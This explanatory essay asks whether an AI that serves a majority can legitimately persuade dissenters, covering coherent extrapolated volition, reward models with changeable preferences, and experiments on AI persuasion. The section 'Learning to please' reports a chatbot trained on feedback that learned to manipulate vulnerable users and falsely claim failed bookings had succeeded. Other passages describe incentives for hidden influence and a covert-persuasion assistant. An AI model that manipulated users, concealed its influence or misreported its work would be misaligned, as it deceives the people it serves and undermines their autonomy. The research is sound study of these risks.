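# Converting dissenters through AI persuasion, and whether the resulting consensus is legitimate

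## What does it mean for an AI that serves a majority to convert those who disagree?

A majority-serving AI is a powerful artificial intelligence whose goals or policies come from what most of a population wants. No such system governs anyone today, but researchers have proposed several designs of roughly this kind, because a machine that acts for everybody seems fairer than one that acts for its owner. Any such AI would have to deal with dissenters, meaning people whose views or values conflict with what the majority wants it to do. It could ignore their wishes, bargain with them, or convert them, which means changing their minds until they agree. It is not obvious whether conversion is the kindest of these options or the worst.

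### Seventy against thirty

Suppose an AI sets the policies for a town of 100 people. Seventy want policy A, 30 want policy B, and the town cannot have both in full.

Suppose 70 people in a town of 100 want policy A and 30 want policy B. An AI that serves the majority can overrule the 30. Policy A then takes effect, which leaves 70 people content and 30 living under a rule they reject. But the 30 keep their opinion, and if they persuade 21 of the other 70, they will have 51 votes and the town will get B next year.

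The AI can compromise, perhaps by weakening A or exempting the 30 from the parts they hate most. Neither side gets everything it wants, and both keep their original views.

The AI can instead convert the 30 dissenters by talking to each of them until they want A as well. Policy A then takes effect with no objections, and nobody is left to reopen the question. An observer who saw only that all 100 people agreed could not tell whether the AI had shown the 30 that they were mistaken or had worn them down.

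How people would judge the conversion depends heavily on what A and B are. If the town is arguing about where to build a bridge, and the 30 have misread the flood maps, most people would call converting them a favour. Far fewer would call it that if A were the majority's religion.

Persuasion means changing someone's mind by communication, fairly or unfairly. Rational persuasion is the fair kind, in which the speaker gives reasons and evidence that the listener can inspect and reject. Manipulation influences people without force, by misleading them, exploiting them or going around their judgement, though philosophers disagree about where it begins. Coercion gets compliance by force or the threat of a penalty, and it need not change anybody's mind. Legitimacy is a power's right to rule, which is different from the fact that people obey it. Democracies rest much of their legitimacy on the consent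 of the governed, so it matters a good deal whether the town's unanimous vote counts as consent. If the AI produced the agreement, it has in a sense given itself the consent that was supposed to come from the town.

### What people would want if they knew more

The usual starting point is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a goal for a future superintelligence that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In his first example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He wrongly guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box. A friend who knows the diamond is in box B but gives him box A has done what Fred said without helping him. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of box A his decision, and what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was his volition. CEV extends this idea to all of humanity. The AI works out what people would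 want if they knew more, had more time to think, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up together for longer. It then acts where those wishes agree.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later and plainer account of the proposal, gives an example closer to real dissent. Somebody wants revenge on a rival family, but would change their mind after a long conversation about what revenge does to civilisations. Under the proposal, the AI should act on the view they would hold after that conversation.

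But the conversation never takes place. CEV rests on a prediction about where argument would lead, and the person may go on wanting revenge. In the town, suppose the AI predicts that the 30 would come round to A given the facts and a few years of reflection. If it introduces A now, while they still want B, it overrules them and uses a hypothetical conversion to justify doing so. Real conversion would make the actual people match the prediction, but Yudkowsky did not want the AI to do this. He wanted a CEV that would "shut up and help". He guessed that one which argued with humanity, or even displayed its reasoning, "would hurt us", because people ought to invent their own philosophies.

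He set a stricter rule for dealings between people. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his answer is final, and no politician may keep claiming to act for him. He did not apply this rule to machines because he thought they call for different precautions.

Yudkowsky said that CEV would take strength of feeling into account rather than hold a simple majority vote, so a weak and muddled preference among 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one among 10%. The 30 might therefore win if they care deeply about B and the 70 barely care about A. Where people's improved wishes don't agree, Arbital recommends that the AI not intervene. For example, it should stop a rogue machine from killing everyone, but it shouldn't decide people's pizza toppings.

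Yudkowsky weakened this protection in the same 2004 essay by making his weighting rules optional, because he feared that a permanent need for compromise would block better rules later. He also conceded that if 80% of humanity formed one coherent bloc, it might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, or to ensure that the 20% grew up as selfish as the 80%, which would be a form of conversion. When a reader objected that CEV could coerce individuals, he replied that writing a bill of rights into the machine would amount to the programmers taking over the world. He said the most they could do was appoint a "Last Judge", a person who inspects the predicted outcome and can switch the machine off.

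### The bloc of 51%

Thomas Cederborg (2025), in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, sharpens this worry with an idea from voting theory. The Condorcet criterion requires a voting rule to choose any option that beats every other option in a one-on-one vote. Cederborg imagines a "Condorcet AI" that consults the extrapolated wishes of billions of people and always follows this criterion. If 51% of them agreed about everything and thought it would be "sort of nice", all else equal, for the AI to hurt the other 49% as much as possible, that outcome would beat any alternative by 51 to 49, and the AI would carry it out. The majority's preference could be weak, because the criterion ignores how strongly people hold their preferences.

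Cederborg explains that elections between human politicians do not usually end this way because a majority that barely cares about persecuting its neighbours will not start a civil war over it, and constitutional checks also constrain the majority. With a sufficiently powerful AI, the majority could persecute its neighbours without giving up or risking anything.

One repair is to make victory uncertain. In a parliamentary version of CEV, every person has a delegate, and the delegates bargain as if a randomly drawn vote would decide the outcome. The town's 70 would then face a 30% chance of getting B in full, which would give them a reason to offer the 30 something. But Cederborg (2023) found a flaw in this in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*. Suppose a tiny group of fanatics regards everyone else as heretics and wants the AI to hurt them as much as possible. The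 heretics' delegates would vote for a lesser but still dreadful punishment to avoid even a small chance of the worst one.

In a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky accepts the criticism and gives a numerical example. Suppose 1% of people would prefer hell for everybody else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If the other 99% all want much the same heaven, an ordinary person values the random draw at 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than nothing. Ordinary people would therefore rather give the fanatics the entire future than take the gamble.

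Cederborg later added a variant that divides the heretics into mild ones, who are open to converting as part of a negotiated settlement, and severe ones, who are not. The mild heretics escape punishment by converting and voting for an outcome in which the AI hurts the severe heretics as much as it can, within certain limits. Every convert agrees to convert, but does so under threat. This is coercion, and a recorded "yes" would not reveal it. The settlement also leaves the severe heretics to face the fanatics without the mild ones.

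Most of Cederborg's work concerns harm to minorities, but the 2025 post includes a case of conversion, a gentler use of the same power. Dave cracks his knuckles and wants to remain the sort of person who likes doing so. Everyone else wants him to stop being that sort of person. They agree on everything else, and the AI can alter Dave without side effects. Cederborg argues that any AI that does what the group wants will alter Dave, and that any AI that gives Dave a meaningful say over the preferences it adopts about him will leave him alone, so no design can do both. He thinks a safe AI must give people that say, and therefore must not be an AI that does what a group wants.

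Cederborg's case removes nearly everything that might soften the conflict. He stipulates that nobody in the group cares about autonomy, and his AI modifies Dave directly, without offering him any arguments. In a real town, many of the 70 would dislike an AI modifying their neighbours, and the AI would have to count that dislike too. Dave would then be safe, but only as long as enough other people felt that way, which is roughly Cederborg's complaint.

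His own suggestion, from the 2023 post, is that the AI ignore a preference about some person, Steve, unless it expresses concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of the AI counting it. This rules out torturers' preferences but not always missionaries', because missionaries are often concerned for the well-being of the people they convert. If the 70 sincerely believe that the 30 would be happier wanting A, the AI would still count their wish for the 30 to want A.

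Perhaps nobody will build such an AI. A commenter on the 2025 post argued that the first powerful AIs will more likely follow instructions, and that their builders would rather serve their own goals than everyone's. Cederborg answered that an obedient AI may only be an intermediate step, because a coalition of governments that controlled one could later decide to build a successor that serves the whole population.

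### The manufacture of consent

Long before anyone worried about AI, people suspected that the powerful can produce the agreement they rely on. The standard phrase for this, "manufacture of consent", comes from the American journalist Walter Lippmann. openDemocracy's *walter lippmann and american journalism today* traces his concern to the aftermath of the First World War, when he examined the press's part in the collapse of progressive hopes. He asked whether government by consent could survive while the manufacture of consent was "an unregulated private enterprise". In *Public Opinion* (1922), he added that the process was "capable of great refinements" and that anyone who understood it could manipulate it (the passage is reproduced in The Art and Popular Culture Encyclopedia's *Public Opinion (book)*). Many later readers took him for an advocate. Jansen (2013), in *Semantic Tyranny*, traces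 this mistake to Edward Bernays, a pioneer of public relations, whose 1923 book turned Lippmann's attack on the trade into a defence of it. Herman and Chomsky (1988) took the title of *Manufacturing Consent* from the phrase and applied it to the mass media, which in their account instil the values and beliefs that fit people into the institutions of an unequal society. In these books, newspapers, broadcasters and publicity agents manufacture consent, mostly by addressing crowds. An AI serving the majority could persuade the 30 one at a time, and the same system would then carry out the policy.

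### Two answers

People who favour conversion can argue that it treats the 30 as people who can reason. The 70 can outvote them without answering their arguments, but someone who sets out to persuade them has to learn what they believe and why, offer reasons they could accept, and risk hearing a good reply. If the reasons are sound, a person who changes their mind loses only a mistaken belief. Fred does not feel insulted when a friend tells him the diamond is in box B, and he would have more cause to resent a friend who knew and kept quiet. On this view, a vote is a fallback for when the town runs out of time to argue.

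Opponents can grant nearly all of this for human persuaders. A campaigner who goes door to door among the 30 persuades some of them, fails with others, and is occasionally persuaded to want B. But suppose an AI persuades everyone, whichever side it takes. It could just as surely have persuaded the 70 to want B, so the fact that the 30 now want A is no evidence that A is better. The rule that Fred's continued disagreement settles the matter protects him only if he can hear the argument and still disagree, and nobody who hears this AI ever does. The AI could sincerely promise to respect every remaining dissenter, but the promise would protect nobody because no dissenters would remain.

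That persuader is an extreme case. In experiments, existing chatbots shift opinions only partially, and the further real systems fall short of the ideal, the weaker the objection becomes. But some of it remains. If the AI converts only 25 of the 30, the remaining five need 46 recruits to win a vote, while the original group needed 21.

The two sides also tend to have different kinds of disagreement in mind. Fred is wrong about a fact, which anyone can check by opening the box. Dave likes cracking his knuckles and other people wish he didn't, but he has no mistaken belief to correct. Political disputes usually involve both factual mistakes and conflicting values, often in the same sentence, so even a scrupulously honest AI talking to the 30 would have to judge when it had finished correcting their mistakes and had started trying to change their values.

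## Why would an AI built to satisfy people try to change what they want?

An AI built to satisfy people can have a reason to convert dissenters even if nobody tells it to. People are satisfied when what they get matches what they want, so the AI can satisfy them by changing either one. Its designers presumably intend it to change what people get. But the town can have only one policy, so once the AI has settled on A, it can satisfy the 30 only by changing what they want.

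### Two scores for one campaign

Each resident who gets the policy they want adds one unit of satisfaction to the score. If the AI simply imposes A, the score is 70. If it first talks to all 30 dissenters and 25 of them end up wanting A, 95 people get the policy they want. The dissenters find the conversations tiresome, which subtracts 0.2 units for each of them, or 6 in total, so the score is 95 − 6 = 89.

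That figure uses the preferences people hold at the end. If we use the preferences they held at the start, the 25 converts are still living under a policy they rejected, and the campaign did nothing but annoy 30 people. The score is then 70 − 6 = 64, which is worse than imposing A. An AI that maximises the first figure will try to convert the dissenters and one that maximises the second won't, even if both predict the same events.

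If the score counts people's final preferences, the AI doesn't have to be especially persuasive, because the campaign raises its score once it converts more than six of the 30 people who prefer B. The result also doesn't depend on A being the majority's choice. If the AI could convert the 70 who prefer A at the same rate and with the same deduction per person, it would win over about 58 of them and lose 14 units, for a score of 30 + 58 − 14 = 74. That is still higher than the score of 70 for imposing A and persuading nobody. The AI targets the minority only because there are fewer people to persuade.

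The 0.2 units subtracted for each conversation represent people's dislike of pressure. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions. If the deduction were more than about 0.83 units per conversation, the campaign would not raise the score, even when judged by final preferences. But people can resent only the pressure they notice. A campaign that nobody recognised as one would avoid the deduction and score 95, so people's dislike of pressure discourages the AI from influencing them but also gives it a reason to hide any influence.

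### Which Bob should the AI please?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) formulates this problem mathematically. It starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of an AI that acts step by step. An MDP has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores each step. The AI looks for the strategy with the highest expected total reward, and the reward function never changes.

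The Dynamic Reward MDP adds a set of "cognitive states", which cover a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the transition function now describes how the AI's actions change the person as well as the world. The same step can therefore earn a high reward in one cognitive state and a low reward in another.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob scores the first exposure at −100, but once converted he scores every later one at +100. If the AI adds up his verdicts as he gives them, exposure becomes worthwhile from the third step. No strategy is best by the standards of both the original and the converted Bob, which they call normative ambiguity. They also point out that the same numbers could describe other cases, including some where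 the influence seems desirable, so the mathematics alone does not show whether the AI is corrupting Bob or educating him.

The paper models one person but suggests that the changing reward functions could also represent the combined preferences of a group, such as the town. It then compares eight rules for deciding which preferences count.

Under real-time reward, the AI's reward at each moment depends on the preferences the person has at that moment. Recommender systems that maximise clicks work roughly this way. The AI will accept displeasure now for approval later, as it does with Bob. In the town, it loses 6 units once and gains 25 more in every following year. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases where a person can change only once and cannot change back. If the average reward after the change would be higher than any the AI could achieve without it, changing the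 person is optimal over a long enough period.

Final reward scores the whole history by the preferences held at the end, which is how the campaign got its 89. This rule has some justification, since people often judge better in hindsight, but it ignores the earlier person's objections. Carroll and colleagues compare it to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots, in which people compare finished answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Myopic reward makes the AI look only one step ahead. This prevents long campaigns, but not clickbait, which works in a single step. It also makes the AI less useful, because it cannot plan.

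An obvious fix, called initial reward, is to let only the original person judge. In the town, this gives the 64 that protects the 30. But if the AI first meets Bob when he is already a conspiracy theorist, it will turn him back into one whenever he recovers. It may even change people while serving their original wishes. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although becoming one would make him hate the life. An AI that serves the original Derek's wishes makes him a poet and keeps him one.

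Natural shifts reward uses the preferences people would have developed without the AI. It allows for ordinary changes of mind, but it gives up any improvement the AI could have helped with, and it doesn't save Derek. Privileged reward treats one set of preferences as the correct one, and Carroll and colleagues count coherent extrapolated volition as an example. Somebody has to choose that set, and an AI that serves those preferences can still push the person's actual preferences away from them.

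The last two rules restrict influence directly. Constrained real-time reward allows only strategies under which people's preferences develop exactly as they would have without the AI. In the town, the AI could not tell a dissenter that they had misread the flood map if this would change their mind. ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability") allows influence if every version of the person, before and after, rates the AI's strategy at least as highly as inaction. Among the strategies that pass, it selects one that cannot be made better for one version without making it worse for another. If inaction in the town means imposing A without a campaign, the campaign fails this test because 64 is less than 70. In Bob's case, only inaction passes. The rule is safe, but the AI would do nothing in many situations where people might want its help.

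### Learning to please

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a real system would act on the incentive to manipulate users. They repeatedly retrained a small, safety-trained chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was agreeing with extreme political views, encouraging users who wanted to take drugs, and reporting that it had booked tickets when the booking had failed. When only 2% of the simulated therapy clients would reward harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise and encourage those clients while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them) mostly missed the change.

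The attempted fixes did not work well. Mixing in ordinary safety training made little difference, even when it supplied up to 75% of the data. Williams and colleagues also used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings, but then learned to talk users out of travelling, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York. It could not supply the ticket and could no longer claim that it had, so it made people want the ticket less, which is a small-scale version of the town's conversion problem.

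In its written reasoning, the chatbot almost always justified its harmful behaviour by appealing to the user's well-being. Cederborg's filter for concern about well-being might therefore let through AIs that manipulate people as well as AIs that try to convert them.

Real people might not have rewarded the same things. In one of the scenarios, simulated users who took a harmful action went on to enjoy it, which the experimenters call unrealistic. Much of what the chatbot learned was to agree with users, which is the opposite of converting them. A system that serves one person at a time can adopt that person's opinions, but an AI that carries out a single policy for 100 people can't do this for both sides. It can tell the 30 who prefer B that B is a good idea, but they will notice when A takes effect, unless it lies about that too.

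In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for similar problems in 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, searching for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received above-average approval. Approval was also above average where users had visibly adopted false beliefs, but well below average where they had acted on the AI's advice in ways that clashed with their values, and often regretted it. Developers can therefore use ratings to detect influence that people regret, but relying on ratings also rewards influence that people never notice.

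Training on human preferences may explain less of today's flattery than researchers used to think. When Sharma and colleagues used a standard preference model to select among candidate answers, the share of answers that adopted the user's judgement hardly changed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human choices between answers. People chose the more agreeable answer more often, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and often when the user was right. Personal information had a clearer effect. Across 14 models, adding a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training and found that most of the sycophancy was present before preference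 training began. Preference training increased it in only four of nine comparisons.

These results make it harder to blame human feedback for the habits of current chatbots. They are less informative about the town's AI, because they come from ordinary training on people's choices between answers. Williams and colleagues optimised a model against the very users it could influence, which is much closer to the situation of an AI that has to keep a population satisfied.

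### A budget for influence

Some researchers now want to govern AI's influence on preferences rather than remove it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD would usually recommend doing nothing. They would let an AI pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being under five constraints. The AI must not set the person's immediate wants against their deeper values, and the person must endorse the course of events in retrospect. The AI must also limit how far and how fast it shifts their preferences, avoid worsening the factual errors behind those preferences, and keep their options open when it is unsure what they want.

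To limit its influence, the AI compares the person's expected preferences at each step with those they would have under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. The gap must stay below δ at every step, and the sum of the gaps must stay below B.

The budget has to provide most of the protection, because the endorsement test judges events by the preferences the person holds at the end. The town's 25 converts would easily pass that test, whether or not their approval amounts to consent. Kanwal and Tran leave open the size of the budget, the baseline and the measure of distance. A limit per person also doesn't restrict how many people the AI can persuade. If the 25 were already nearly undecided, a small nudge to each of them, well within budget, would take support for A from 70 to 95.

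*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) treats the same difficulty as a measurement problem. Once an AI can shape preferences, what people buy or keep using no longer shows that they are better off. Its proposed safeguards include disclosure, reversibility and independent measures of well-being. In the town, an independent measure could show whether the converts' lives had improved or they had merely stopped minding A.

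Leaving people's values alone is also risky. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) simulates a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Each assistant keeps a running estimate M of its user's values V, and at every step it pulls the user towards that estimate by α(M − V), where α is the strength of the pull. Because the estimate lags behind the user's values, a strong, constant pull keeps people close to their past values while the world changes. Letting α adapt reduces this lock-in. If real assistants worked this way, 30 dissenters with loyal assistants might be shielded from good arguments as well as from the majority's AI. However, the simulation assumes that each social environment has a best set of values, which a dissenter may deny.

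### Rulers who prefer a divided public

An AI built to maximize the number of satisfied people gains from every extra convert, while rulers who need only a majority may not. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models an elite that must win majority support for one of two policies, here called A and B. The elite's preferred policy changes as circumstances change at random. A share p of the public supports A. The elite receives a benefit H whenever its preferred policy wins, and shifting support by x has a cost c(x). The cost is convex, so each further step costs more than the one before. The elite's reach is the largest shift whose cost does not exceed the benefit, so c(reach) = H.

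Suppose shifting opinion by x costs the elite c(x) = kx², and getting its way is worth H = 1. With k = 25, the elite's reach, meaning the largest shift that costs no more than it gains, is 0.2. If 60% of the public supports A and the elite wants B, it only has to move opinion by 10 points, because the elite chooses in the model when the public is evenly split. That costs 25 × 0.1² = 0.25, well below the gain of 1. If 70% support A, the move costs exactly 1, leaving no net gain. If better technology lowers k to 4, the reach rises to 0.5, enough to bring even a unanimous public to an even split.

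Kunievsky proves that a single elite either leaves opinion alone or moves it closer to an even split, never towards consensus. The elite may want the other policy later, and a closely divided public is cheaper to swing. Suppose there are two periods and 60% support A. The elite wants A now, has an even chance of wanting B later, and values later benefits at 90% of present ones. With the persuasion-cost parameter k set to 25, its best move is to reduce support for A to about 57%. It still gets A now, and switching to B later would cost less. Cheaper persuasion speeds up this drift.

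If two elites with opposite aims take turns in power, the rival could easily overturn a majority of 57%, so in the same example the first elite does best by raising support for A to 70%. At that level, reversing the majority would cost the rival as much as it would gain. Kunievsky calls such positions "semi-locks", and at this cost of persuasion the town's 70 to 30 split is one of them. With k = 4, the semi-locks move to 0% and 100%, and if persuasion gets any cheaper, no majority is secure. In his simulations of long rivalries, cheap persuasion brings the public back to an even split because neither side can secure a majority.

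The model is deliberately simple. In it, opinion stays wherever the last elite left it, and elites lose nothing from the violence or paralysis that a divided society can suffer. An elite also receives the same H from 51 supporters as from 100, whereas an AI that maximises satisfaction scores 51 in one case and 100 in the other. This AI would keep persuading people even if it expected to change policy later, since at 0.2 units a conversation it could convert them to A this year and to B the next. A government that ran a majority-serving AI might want both a majority and higher satisfaction, and the AI's behaviour would depend on which of them its training had rewarded. If training had rewarded satisfaction, the AI would go on approaching the last five dissenters long after it had the votes for A, until the chance that another conversation would succeed fell below one in five.

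## How well can AI change the minds of people who disagree?

The figure of 25 converts in the town is invented. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports measured conversion rates from experiments with 18,978 conversations. Of the people who opposed a policy and then talked to an AI that argued for it, 48% ended up supporting it. Human persuaders converted between 24% and 34%. At the AI's rate, about 14 of the town's 30 dissenters would come to want A.

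### Debaters against chatbots

Participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, typically for about 14 minutes, with a partner who argued for the statement, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political, and the researchers counted only the shift in agreement beyond the control group's.

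The human persuaders had several advantages. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Another group had finished in the top tenth of an online persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants.

| Persuader | Shift in agreement (percentage points) |
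|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| Leading AI models | about 13 |

The AI beat the uncoached debaters by 4.6 points. For the coached round, 43 of them returned and spent two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the same AI. They could practise against it, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made more factual claims, but their improvement of about one point was too small to distinguish from chance.

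The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally answered in under a second with 294 words, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. Under these limits, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across the human and AI groups, the average number of claims closely predicted how much people changed their minds. The slowed AI still tied with some of the best debaters in the world, so it argues well even without its advantage in speed and length.

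Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and listeners could hardly tell them apart. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and the listener's sense that the partner had "lied or made things up" was 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. This is not very surprising, because 37 claims in 14 minutes is one every 23 seconds, which leaves little time to check any of them.

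The 48% counts anyone who went from opposing a policy to supporting it, even someone who moved only from 45 to 55 on a 100-point scale. An average shift of 13 points could move many lukewarm opponents past the midpoint without changing the views of firm ones. The figure also includes anyone who would have changed sides without a persuader.

Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. If the town's conversions faded in proportion, only two of the 14 converts would still want A, and the AI would have to talk to the others again to keep its gains. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations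 would sustain the effect, add to it or wear people out.

The AI was also better than professional canvassers at getting people to act, at least when it cost them little. In the last experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

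### Elections and telephone calls

People may care less about a policy than about a candidate they have supported for months. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had an AI argue for one of the leading candidates during national campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that across this work and a companion study, opposition voters shifted by 10 percentage points or more in many cases. About a third of the effect in Lin's study lasted for more than a month. The AI also argued over a ballot measure that divided the parties less than the presidential race did, and raised support among sceptics by nearly 15 points, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*.

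These effects are several times larger than the ones researchers usually report for political advertising. But Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, compared the two in a single experiment, where some participants talked to the chatbot Claude 3.7 Sonnet and others watched a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbot was no more persuasive than the video. Some of AI's apparent lead over advertising may therefore come from comparing studies that used different audiences and asked different questions.

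Phone calls should limit an AI that persuades by volume, because nobody can speak 294 words in a second. A team led by Ethan Busby of Brigham Young University tested AI persuasion by phone on about 4,300 American adults and published the results in *PNAS* in late 2026. An AI based on GPT-4o called each person, asked for their views on spending on either national defence or aid to the poor, and argued for the opposite side for two or three minutes. On average, people moved towards the AI's side (Век, *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками*, 2026), and they moved further on defence than on aid to the poor (Dolan, *Researchers used AI phone calls*, 2026). The team mainly wanted to know whether male voices persuade better than female ones, and overall they found no difference. The experiment compared AI voices only with each other (*The Sound of Persuasion*, the lab's summary), so it can't show whether a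 human caller would have done better.

OpenAI compared GPT-4o's voice with human speakers two years earlier. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that spoken conversations with the AI moved opinions 65% as much as conversations with a person, and that the effect had almost disappeared a week later. AI has improved since then, but Hackenburg's experiments used text, so it is hard to say how much of AI's lead over humans would remain in speech.

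### Eight weeks of quiet argument

Researchers asked all of these people to have a political conversation with an AI. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant similar to commercial ones, recruited registered voters from three American states, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

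For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against each user's view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone. It had instructions to do this only when the conversation offered a natural opening, and not to arouse suspicion. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant, and at the end of the eight weeks, one of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

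The eight weeks of quiet argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers spread, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical referendum on a universal basic income of $1,500 a month, the quiet campaign would have shifted the vote by about one percentage point, and the open conversation by 21.

After five weeks, only a third of the quiet assistant's users had encountered the topic of universal basic income (UBI), so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news and put suggested topics on the home page. Even then, 40% of the group never encountered it, though UBI was supposed to be easy to bring up because it relates to jobs and money. Immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations on the platform and abortion in 0.04%.

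But rarity explains only part of the difference. The instruction raised the share of people who heard at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If these additional people had moved as far as those in the open conversation, the average shift would have been about 0.18 standard deviations (0.51 × 0.36). The actual shift was a fifth of that. One reason is that an aside in a conversation about something else is a weak argument. Sentences about UBI totaled a median of 54 words in the quiet conversations and 212 in the open one.

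The timing of the surveys probably matters as well. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, whereas many of the quiet assistant's remarks were days or weeks old by the time of the survey. If the 0.36 effect faded as much as the effect in Hackenburg's experiments, it would shrink to about 0.05, close to the effect of the quiet assistant's remarks over eight weeks.

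The two studies are compatible because Hackenburg's measures how far an argument moves people who have agreed to sit through it, while Velez's finds that little of the argument reaches people who are trying to plan a holiday.

### An audience that cannot leave

A majority-serving AI might not have the quiet assistant's problems. If the town's residents had to use it to apply for benefits, school places and building permits, it could discuss policy A at length with all 30 dissenters, and again whenever the effect wore off. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most research on AI persuasion measures its effect on participants who are made to see the messages. The experiments are therefore a poor guide to an ordinary election campaign, which people can ignore, but a better guide to an AI that nobody can avoid.

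Such an AI would also have less reason to be subtle. Velez's users rated even the quiet version as slightly more biased than the ordinary assistant, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company has to worry about this because its customers can go to a competitor, but the town's residents can't, so their annoyance would deter the AI only as much as the penalty its designers set for it.

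Recognising the persuasion doesn't seem to protect people much, either. People in the open conversation rated it as far more biased, and far more of an attempt to persuade them, than a control group rated a chat about autumn, but they still moved by 0.36 standard deviations.

The full effect may not carry over to a captive audience. Hackenburg's participants had volunteered, were earning about £12 an hour, and could end the conversation after two exchanges. Someone who wants a building permit and gets a lecture on policy A may agree with everything just to get through it. The AI would then record a conversion even though the resident's opinion was unchanged, or perhaps slightly more hostile.

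On the other hand, Velez's team deliberately limited their assistant by changing only its instructions and not training it to be more persuasive. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes an earlier British study of 19 models in which such training made more difference than using a larger model. Telling a model to include many facts also helped, but tailoring arguments to the listener's attitudes and background did little. The town's AI might therefore not need much information about its dissenters, provided that it can keep them in the conversation.

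### Why so little shows up outside the studies

Political campaigns can already use AI to argue with voters, and some used it to send text messages during the 2026 American midterm elections. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes bots that imitate a candidate and hold conversations with thousands of voters at once. If AI is as persuasive as the experiments suggest, we might expect some sign of it in the election results.

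In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for examples of AI persuasion and found none convincing. In one campaign, only 1.7% of the voters that chatbots contacted replied, and between 10% and 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. For every 1,000 voters contacted, that is 17 replies and two or three long conversations, so even converting everyone who stayed that long would have made little difference to the campaign.

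Tadepalli's other election evidence is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, and the Republicans then did worse than the polls had predicted. But advertisements don't test how well AI persuades people in conversation, and many other things can make polls wrong. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations, in which none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread. This mostly shows that few people saw the messages, and leaves open whether the messages would have persuaded a larger audience.

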